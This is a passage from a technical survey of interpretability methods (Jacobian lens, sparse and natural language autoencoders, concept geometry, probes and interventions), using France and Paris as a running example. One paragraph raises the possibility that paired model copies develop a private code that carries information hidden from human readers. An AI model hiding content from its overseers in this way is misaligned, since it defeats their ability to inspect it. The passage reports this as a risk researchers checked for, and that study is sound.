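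Including later positions serves the same purpose, because a model often holds information long before it is likely to write it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses Anthropic invited from outside researchers. The model recalls basketball at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word. Nanda also notes that, in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

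Nanda explains the difference from the tuned lens in a similar way. The tuned lens is a trained map, so it learns what usually follows when the model represents basketball, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. A Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that further processing.

The average can also be misleading, since it need not resemble the Jacobian of any single prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction *v* of length 1, they write the strength of its average effect as a product:

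|*Jv*| = *a* × *ρ*(positions) × *ρ*(contexts)

The number *a* is the average size of the response to a small change along *v*. The other two numbers lie between 0 and 1, and measure how well the responses agree across later positions and across texts. If a direction causes the response (3, 0) in one text and (0, 3) in another, the average is (1.5, 1.5), which has length 2.12. Each response has length 3, so the agreement is 2.12/3, or about 0.71. If the responses are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the average is zero and the J-lens misses the direction, even if the direction has a large effect in each text.

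Ostrow and colleagues measured all three factors in four open models. J-lens directions had consistently more coherent effects than random ones, as the theory predicts. The direction for France should have coherent effects because France means much the same thing in most texts. A concept that the model uses differently in each context could be missing from the readout.

### How the readout changes with depth

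Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers they renumbered from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens output was mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the top tokens often named concepts that were neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, the top tokens were instead predictions of the next token.

In one experiment, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the state partway through "crookedly". In many of the middle layers the top token was "orange", and in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word.

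The early noise could mean that the first layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that they contain them in a form the J-lens can't read. To look for a change in the model without using the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the starting vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the proportions gradually and measured which country's state the result was closer to. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend shifted. So the model does change at that depth, but the early layers could still hold concepts that the lens misses.

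The following table applies these results to the state at "is" in the France prompt. Its entries are predictions, not measurements:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Nonsense | Common words, largely regardless of the prompt | Noise |
| Middle layers | Nonsense, then "France" | "Paris" | "capital" and "France", then "Paris" |
| Last layers | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Paris" |

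Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for tasks such as rhyming and arithmetic. A J-lens computed from as few as ten passages beat both other lenses.

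### The J-space and its small share of the state

The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so every state exactly equals some combination of J-lens vectors, but such a combination would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive strengths. The J-space is their name for the set of states that these sums can produce. A state's J-space component is the closest point to it in that set.

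The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the middle layers, after about 25 J-lens vectors, adding another typically helped no more than adding a random direction. The 25 vectors do not represent 25 independent ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at once, even across all the middle layers combined. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that many of the tokens describe different aspects of a single object or situation.

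The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also calculated vectors for many concepts by taking the state after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts. A median of 6–7% of the variance of these vectors lay in the J-space. Since variance depends on squared length, the J-space part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

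This small part still accounted for most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. They swapped one concept for another using either the J-space parts of the two vectors or the remainders, scaled to the same size. The new concept reached the top five predictions in 59% of trials with the J-space parts and 5% with the remainders.

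The result is consistent with a proof by Ostrow and colleagues that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. Variance measures how much the states differ along a direction, while the J-lens measures how much a change along that direction affects the output. Most of the variance could come from grammar and other information that the model tracks but never has to output as words.

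### Limits and replications of the J-lens

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "France" is usually one token, but many vocabularies split "Liechtenstein" or "Burkina Faso" into several. In one of Anthropic's examples, the lens showed only the fragment "phot" when the model had to represent photosynthesis.

To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for the directions in which states vary most. The lens found "photosynthesis", and its success did not depend on how many tokens a word had. But it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

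Even when a readout contains the right words, it does not show how they are related. "France", "Italy" and "capital" could describe a question about the capital of France that also mentions Italy, or one about the capital of Italy that also mentions France. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens.

Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages. They again found intermediate concepts with the J-lens in tasks that involved several languages or misspelled words. The layers fell into less distinct groups than in Claude, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the setup had mistakes or the model was weaker. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some important concepts and produce many false positives, and thinks it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for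 confirming them. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on the comparison with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain consciousness.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports much worse results for the J-lens. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further on, where it should have had an advantage. The test did not cover unspoken intermediate concepts, and it used models with at most 355 million parameters, from a family on which the logit lens works unusually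 well.

Other people have extended the method to more models. *JLence* reimplements it for small Qwen and Gemma models on a laptop, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone inspect readouts from open models in a browser. By November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) had added a modified version called the J++ Lens and another tool called the ICA Lens. For *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI model design and run further experiments almost autonomously. In these experiments, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect on the output remained at the next token, and only 3–6% remained in the deepest layers. In longer texts, the effect kept shrinking with distance at every depth, so the middle layers don't seem to hold a concept at constant strength for the rest of a text.

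The J-lens can also describe directions from other methods. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot product between their J-lens vectors and a given direction. If the top tokens for a France direction found with labelled prompts were "French" and "Paris", that would suggest the direction contains more than the country.

### Sparse autoencoders

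A sparse autoencoder is not limited to the vocabulary. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of states, usually from one layer, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. Its first step gives every direction, or feature, a strength of zero or more:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

The second step adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of *W*₂, in proportion to these strengths:

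*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. The columns of *W*₂ have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features. The dictionary usually has many more features than the state has dimensions, because researchers expect the model to store its concepts in superposition.

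The features come without names, so a person or another model labels each one by reading the texts in which it is strongest and looking for what they share. For a France feature, nearly all of these texts would involve France. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found such features for Belgium, Canada and other countries in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many responded to descriptions of the country as well as to its name. We would expect only a few features to be active at "is", perhaps ones for France, for requests for a capital and for Paris.

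The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. A France feature could split into features for French politics, French cities and travel in France, so there may be no single France direction to find.

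Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that the state at "Paris" contains one unit of France and one unit of something specific to Paris, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would reconstruct it with a total strength of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions would need a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a Paris feature that includes France. The France feature is then inactive at "Paris" but still active at "Lyon" and "Normandy". In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found this in spelling features, such as a feature for words starting with "s" that was inactive at "short".

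Absorption could affect the France prompt too. By the upper layers, the state at "is" favours "Paris", so the Paris feature might be active and the France feature inactive even though the state still represents France. A dictionary can also lack a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make better detectors than ordinary probes, since their features should already correspond to concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training classifiers on the features instead of the states. They chose conditions that should favour the features, such as very few training examples, mislabelled examples or new kinds of test data. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.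 That year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that the features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results concern concepts that have labels, where a probe has an obvious advantage. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders to explore what a model represents, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variant in June. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, along with many more unimportant ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features lined up with the J-space, and that most of the others dealt with syntax and similar bookkeeping. Because the J-lens selects concepts the model could name, a sparse autoencoder is better for finding what else the state contains.

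### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a state in place of one token's starting vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy receives only this text and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards both for reducing the error:

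error = |original state − rebuilt state|²

The two copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each state. Without this step, the descriptions are nonsense. The first copy then generates several descriptions of the same state, and training reinforces the ones that let the second copy rebuild the state more accurately. A separate penalty discourages the first copy from drifting away from ordinary language.

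Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success as the share of the states' variance that the rebuilt states reproduce. Always guessing the average state would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. The descriptions therefore convey much, but not all, of what distinguishes one state from another.

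For the state at "is", a description might mention a geography question about France whose expected answer is Paris. Unlike a list of tokens, the description can express how the concepts relate, and it can use names of any length. But each autoencoder covers only one layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model in the main evaluations, so it would not show how the state changes from layer to layer.

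Descriptions can also lead to unplanned discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English.

The main danger is that the description contains things not in the state. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than isolated ones.

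This problem matters for the France prompt because the model that writes the description has also learned that Paris is the capital of France, so it could mention Paris even if the state contained only France and a request for a capital. The reconstruction error is of limited help in detecting such mistakes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones increased the error more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

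The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the text carries information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. Nanda considers the method decent, but is not confident enough in it to treat its descriptions as the truth about a model's state.

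One way to test a description is to edit it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt a state from both the original and the edited description. They then added the difference between these two states to the model's own state. The new ending appeared in about half of the attempts, some of them incoherent.

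## How the directions for France, Paris and Europe are arranged

A model that represents France as a direction also needs directions for Paris, Europe and capitals in general. Researchers have found more order among these directions than is needed to keep them from interfering with one another too much. The offset between the representations of a country and its capital is often similar across countries, and related concepts tend to have overlapping directions. Researchers can also use a probe to recover a rough map of the world from the model's activations at place names. They still dispute how much of this order reflects meaning, because high-dimensional geometry and the statistics of text can produce some of it on their own.

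### Analogies as arithmetic

The regular offsets that Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 turn an analogy into a sum. To find the word that is to China as Athens is to Greece, one subtracts the vector for "Greece" from the vector for "Athens", adds the vector for "China" and looks for the nearest word:

Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

If the sum is exact, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

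Accuracy on such analogies depended heavily on the questions. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one test but, as Lee and colleagues point out, less than 30% on a larger one, the Big Analogy Test Set of 2016.

A language model's activations at a word carry much more than the word's meaning, which makes vector arithmetic harder. At "boat", for example, a model may also represent that the word is in lower case, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that such information interferes with analogies.

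An invented example shows how spelling could make Athens − Greece + China land nearest to the wrong word. Suppose that each state is the sum of a place, a spelling and, for capitals, a "capital" component. The "capital" component and each spelling have length 2, and all the components are perpendicular. Athens − Greece + China then contains the right place and the "capital" component, but it also contains the spellings of Athens, Greece and China instead of the spelling of Beijing. Its distance from Beijing is √(4 × 2²) = 4, while its distance from China is √(2² + 2 × 2²), or about 3.5, so the nearest word is "China". If we shrink every spelling to a length of 0.5, the distances become 1 and about 2.1, and the nearest word is "Beijing".

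To remove the spelling, Feucht and colleagues used attention heads that already do something similar. Some heads in Llama-2-7b copy the meaning of an earlier word, and others copy its exact tokens. What a head can copy depends on two of its matrices: *V*, which computes the values, and *O*, which converts them into an addition to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues added up the products of these matrices for the 80 heads that copy meaning most strongly:

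*L* = the sum of *OV* over the 80 heads

They then multiplied every word's state by *L*, a matrix they call the concept lens, before doing the arithmetic. They put the same phrase before each word, such as "She travelled to" for places, to make clear which sense they meant. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the raw states and 80% with the transformed ones. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers when it was given five solved examples.

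A second matrix, made from the heads that copy exact tokens, did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either matrix could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the second could add an "s" to verbs, a change that has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. Feucht and colleagues could reduce each matrix to its 256 strongest directions without losing accuracy, so the information needed for these analogies seems to occupy a small part of the 4,096 dimensions.

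The test was easier than free recall because the arithmetic only had to pick the right word from those in the same task, such as "Beijing" from a set of capitals and countries. Some relations can't form parallelograms. For opposites, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, which is true only if both are zero. Linear relational embeddings are more flexible because they multiply the state by a matrix as well as adding a vector.

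### The step from a country to its capital

A parallelogram is only one thing that "linear" can mean. In the 2023 work discussed earlier, Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of the term, and the relation between countries and capitals illustrates each.

In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words point the same way, so the unembedding row for "Paris" minus the row for "France" should be parallel to the row for "Tokyo" minus the row for "Japan". In the measurement sense, we read the concept by taking the dot product with one vector, which shows whether the model is about to name a capital or a country. In the intervention sense, we write the concept by adding a vector, which makes a capital more likely than its country without changing unrelated choices, such as whether to write in English or French.

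Park and colleagues tested the subspace sense on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They took 22 of these from the Big Analogy Test Set, on which GloVe had done badly. For each pair of words, they averaged the differences between the two words in all the other pairs for that concept, then measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along that average. The differences for pairs of countries and capitals extended much further than those for random pairs of words, as did the differences for every other concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. They left out any name that the model splits into several tokens, so the test covered mainly common names.

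Park and colleagues tested the other two senses on different concepts. A French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from pairs of translated words, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. When they added a male-to-female vector to the state after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. They also proved that the three senses agree in the last layer if one measures angles in the right way.

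### Why angles need a chosen inner product

Whether the directions for France and Paris are close depends on how we measure angles, and training does not determine which measure to use. Take two differences between unembedding rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. As described earlier, we can double the first number of every row and halve the first number of every last-layer state without changing any prediction. The two differences then become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6.

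Park and colleagues therefore require concepts that can vary independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, to have perpendicular directions. An inner product is a generalised dot product, and they call one that meets this requirement a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that a randomly chosen word's value on one such concept reveals almost nothing about its value on the other. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their formula for two vectors *u* and *v* is

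⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *v*

Here Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding's rows, which records how much each number varies across the vocabulary and how the numbers vary together. Suppose that after the doubling the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The formula then divides each product by the variance, which gives 2 × 2/4 + 1 × (−1)/1 = 0, so the two differences are perpendicular again. One can get the same result by "whitening" the rows (rescaling them until every direction has the same variance) and then using the ordinary dot product. Other formulas would also satisfy the requirement, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest.

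Under this inner product, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but related ones overlapped. The English-to-French direction overlapped with French-to-German but hardly at all with German-to-Spanish, which does not involve French. The ordinary dot product showed some of the same pattern, but it also made the direction from common to rare words overlap with those of many unrelated concepts.

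The choice of inner product matters in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding rows and found coherent features only when it whitened the rows first. *When Language Representations Interact* applied the causal inner product to 28 pairs of languages in three models and found that it largely separated them.

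However, near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, from late 2024, points out that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B, whose states have 2,048 numbers, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. Whitening pushes the words' vectors even further apart. When the researchers applied the procedure to emotions, joy came out perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories made of random objects were also nearly perpendicular, as were categories in an unembedding filled with random numbers.

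By default, we would therefore expect the direction for France to be at a right angle to the direction for, say, the past tense, so overlaps between directions are more informative than right angles.

### France as a country and as part of Europe

France is a country and lies within Europe, and neither fact fits the pairs of opposites that Park and colleagues studied first. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to categories such as "animal", each defined by the set of words that belong to it. The paper represents each category as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Ideally, every member of the category has the same dot product with this vector and every other word has a dot product of zero, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog".

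A narrower category should then have a vector made of two perpendicular parts: the vector of the broader category and something specific. The reason is that making the model more likely to name an animal should not change the odds between mammals and birds. In symbols, for a parent category and its child,

parent · (child − parent) = 0

All French cities are European cities, so the rule should apply to France and Europe. As an invented example, let Europe be (2, 0, 0), France (2, 1, 0) and Germany (2, 0, 1). France minus Europe is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to Europe. France and Germany have a cosine of 0.8 because both include the Europe vector. Adding the Europe vector to a state raises its dot products with France and Germany by the same amount, 4.

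Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories. They calculated a vector for each of 593 noun categories, using 70% of the category's words. The remaining words' dot products with their category's vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to a state raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds between reptile and mammal words changed by only 0.06 on average, although individual pairs of words varied more.

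The cosine between a parent and the difference "child − parent" was also near zero, as predicted. When Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random category, the cosine was far from zero, so they concluded that high dimensions alone could not explain the result. Lee and colleagues object that this comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The random category's vector, *r*, is nearly perpendicular to the child's, so (child − *r*) · *r* is about −|*r*|², which can't be zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.71 whatever the model has learned.

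Overlapping word lists can also produce the predicted right angle, even for a meaningless category. Suppose we put "Paris", "seven" and "soup", with vectors *p*, *s* and *u*, in one category. Their average is *m* = (*p* + *s* + *u*)/3. If the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, as they could be after whitening in a model with enough dimensions, then *m* · *p* and *m* · *m* are both 1/3. So *m* · (*p* − *m*) = 0, which means *m* and *p* − *m* are at right angles.

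Another control addresses this objection better. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding rows, so that each word received some other word's vector. The right angles remained as long as the parent's word list contained all the child's words. But when they calculated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled rows and remained for the real ones. So the last layer does seem to reflect some of the hierarchy.

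There is less support for this outside the last layer. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used mathematics, where definitions settle which concept includes which. Every group is a monoid, for example, but not the reverse. Gangloff had a model write texts about 201 concepts and, for each concept, calculated a difference in means from the model's states at the ends of the texts. Concepts that were close in the hierarchy had similar vectors, but the vectors didn't show which of two concepts included the other. A comparison designed to show this was right for only 54–59% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Gangloff also found no right angle between a parent and the difference "child − parent", even when estimating the vectors by Park and colleagues' method.

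The models did represent the missing information. A probe on statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" could distinguish true statements from near misses, such as the same claim about a non-abelian group. Its AUC was about 0.98 in the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. By analogy, the difference-in-means vectors for France and Europe could be similar and not show which contains the other, even if the model represents that Europe contains France.

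*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents a concept by its attributes instead of by a single vector. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a state has the attribute if its dot product with the direction exceeds the threshold. The states that have the attribute form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. "City in Europe" might require two attributes and "French city in Europe" a third, so the region for "French city in Europe" is a smaller one inside the region for "city in Europe".

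Concepts can be combined in two ways. The "meet" of two concepts is the region that satisfies the attributes of both, and the "join" is the smallest region that contains both. The join of France and Germany, for example, might be something like "country in western Europe". With these operations, the concepts form what mathematicians call a lattice.

Xiong tested the proposal on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, but not on countries. GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled which objects had them. For animals, directions in Gemma-7B recovered these labels with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 83%, compared with 45% for random directions. Xiong decided whether one concept includes another by checking whether the narrower one had the broader one's strongest attributes, which gave a best F1 score of 77%. The examples of joins, which should include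 both concepts, are convincing. "Dog" and "wolf" gave "predator", "animal" and "canine". The examples of meets, which should fall under both concepts, are less convincing because the same pair gave "terrier" and "beagle", which are not wolves.

Xiong's method gets better results for inclusion than Gangloff's, but it starts with labelled attributes. Gangloff asked whether the arrangement of simple concept vectors reveals the hierarchy without them.

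### Latitude and longitude

Countries also have positions on a map, which vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for directions that represent latitude and longitude. They ran place names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the state in every layer at the last token of each name. They used three sets of places, covering the world, the United States and New York City.

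They fitted the probes by ridge regression, which finds the weights *W* that minimise

|*Y* − *AW*|² + *λ*|*W*|²

Each row of *A* is the state for one place, and the matching row of *Y* is its latitude and longitude. The two columns of *W* are therefore directions for latitude and longitude. The constant *λ* penalises large weights, which limits overfitting. The exact solution is *W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*.

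For the largest model, the linear probes explained about 90% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, but much less for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The fit improved with depth until about halfway through the layers and then levelled off.

A probe could explain most of the variance on the world map even if the model had no map, by detecting only the country and giving every French place the coordinates of central France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, then tested it on those places. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right location. The two directions therefore capture some geography that applies to countries the probe was not trained on, while the exact positions depend partly on what the probe has learned about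 each country.

If a model represents coordinates like this, they would affect a France direction found by a difference in means. France lies north-east of Peru, so a comparison with Peru would add "north" and "east" to the direction. A comparison with Germany would add "south" and "west" instead. Using comparison countries on all sides of France would reduce this effect. A single straight direction also can't express how longitude wraps around the globe. Later work found circular representations of some other concepts.

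### Separating a city's country, continent and language

A city's coordinates, country, continent and language are related, so a model might store them together or in separate parts of its state. Probes can't show which, because a probe can predict a city's continent from its country. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, changes the model's states to test whether these attributes are stored separately.

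For cities, RAVEL covers the country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Researchers use an interpretability method to find the part of the state that may hold one of these attributes, such as the country. They then copy that part from the state at "Tokyo" into the state at "Paris" and question the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but still place it in Europe and name French as the language. The benchmark scores both how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

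In Llama-2-7b, the best method was one Huang and colleagues developed for the benchmark. It learns a rotation of the activation space and selects some of the rotated dimensions, so an attribute can occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. Training rewards the method both for changing the chosen attribute and for preserving the others. But no method separated all the attributes. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, whereas continent and language were easier to separate.

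With the invented vectors for Europe, France and Germany, replacing the whole France vector with one for Japan would also remove the Europe part, so the model would change its answer about the continent too. Copying only the part specific to each country could avoid this. But later layers may also compute one attribute from another. If they compute the language from the country, then changing the country in Paris's representation to Japan will make the model answer "Japanese" when asked about the language, however well the earlier activations separate country and language.

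### Why linear structure forms

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that training on next-word prediction encourages the step from France to Paris to be parallel to the step from China to Beijing, although the design of a transformer doesn't require this. They give two reasons, based on a simplified model of language in which a text determines the answers to some yes-or-no concepts but not others.

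One reason involves texts that leave the concept open. After "She travelled to", the next word could be a country or a capital. Suppose that the odds of the capital against its country are the same for every country. In the last layer, the log-odds of two words equal the difference between their scores, so for the state *h*,

*h* · (Paris − France) = *h* · (Beijing − China)

where each name stands for its unembedding row. The two steps can then differ only in directions perpendicular to *h*. If the same is true for many texts, with states that point in many directions, there is little room left for a difference.

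Real text doesn't meet this condition exactly. Writers mention Australia far more often than Canberra, but Paris almost as often as France. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about texts that settle the concept. After "The capital of France is", the word "France" should have a probability near zero. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "France". They prove that if the states of the texts stay fixed, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, turns each step towards the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. This is the direction a support vector machine would find. Since it is the same for every pair, the steps become parallel.

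In the full model, the states also change during training, and Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent then tends to align the reading and writing vectors. Gradient descent can also make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which would explain why that product worked fairly well for Park and colleagues. Simulations and some tests on LLaMA-2 supported the theory. The proofs cover only the last layer, though, and don't explain why some relations are linear and others are not.

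Part of the answer may be how often a model sees the two names together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as France's capital in GPT-J and two versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public. For each relation, they calculated a linear relational embedding from eight examples and used it to edit the state at one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. They recorded how often this worked, and counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence.

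The correlation between the success of the edits and these counts was 0.82. Counting only the subject gave 0.66, and counting only the answer gave 0.59, so what matters most seems to be that the two appear together. Above a certain average count, the edits worked more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Average number of joint appearances |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
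| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The threshold for OLMo applied at every stage of training, so a relation that passed it early was already linear with most of the training still to come. The smaller model needed more examples, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

This may explain why the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked well for the capitals of countries but often failed for the chief executives of companies. France and Paris appear together in very many texts, whereas most companies and their chief executives do not. The pattern is even clearer for stars and their constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time, and the average star had appeared with its constellation in only about 21 sequences. The model evidently retrieves these facts in some other way.

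The link is strong enough that linearity can be used to estimate frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo that uses how linear a name's relations are to estimate how often the name occurs in the training data. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates for the answers were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for estimates based on the language model's accuracy and confidence. But this evidence is all correlational, and common relations may also be simpler or more regular than rare ones. No one has shown that adding joint mentions of companies and their chief executives would make that relation linear.

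The fact that related concepts appear in the same texts may also explain why their directions overlap. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder features that are active in the same texts tend to have similar directions, with features for mathematics and code forming a cluster. In Gangloff's experiment, simple word counts predicted the distances between mathematical concepts at least as well as the model's states did. Once Gangloff removed what the word counts could explain, the states no longer showed which concepts were close. The directions for France and Paris could therefore overlap simply because the two names occur in similar texts, and not because the model stores Paris as the capital of France.

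## Swapping France for another country inside the model

The directions for France, Paris and Europe can form an orderly pattern even if the model never uses them. A probe or a lens can find France in a state, but it can't show whether later layers use it or whether it is a by-product of some other computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers change the concept while the model is running and check whether the answer changes too.

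*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which the same readable concept mattered for some tasks and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (for example, name a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or check whether the passage changed language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens output about equally often in all four tasks.

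The researchers then replaced Spanish with French in the model's internal states. The model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. We therefore can't tell from seeing "Spanish" in a readout whether a task depends on it.

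### Removing, adding and copying

One kind of intervention removes a direction. If *v* is a France direction of length 1, subtracting the state's projection onto it sets the France reading to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

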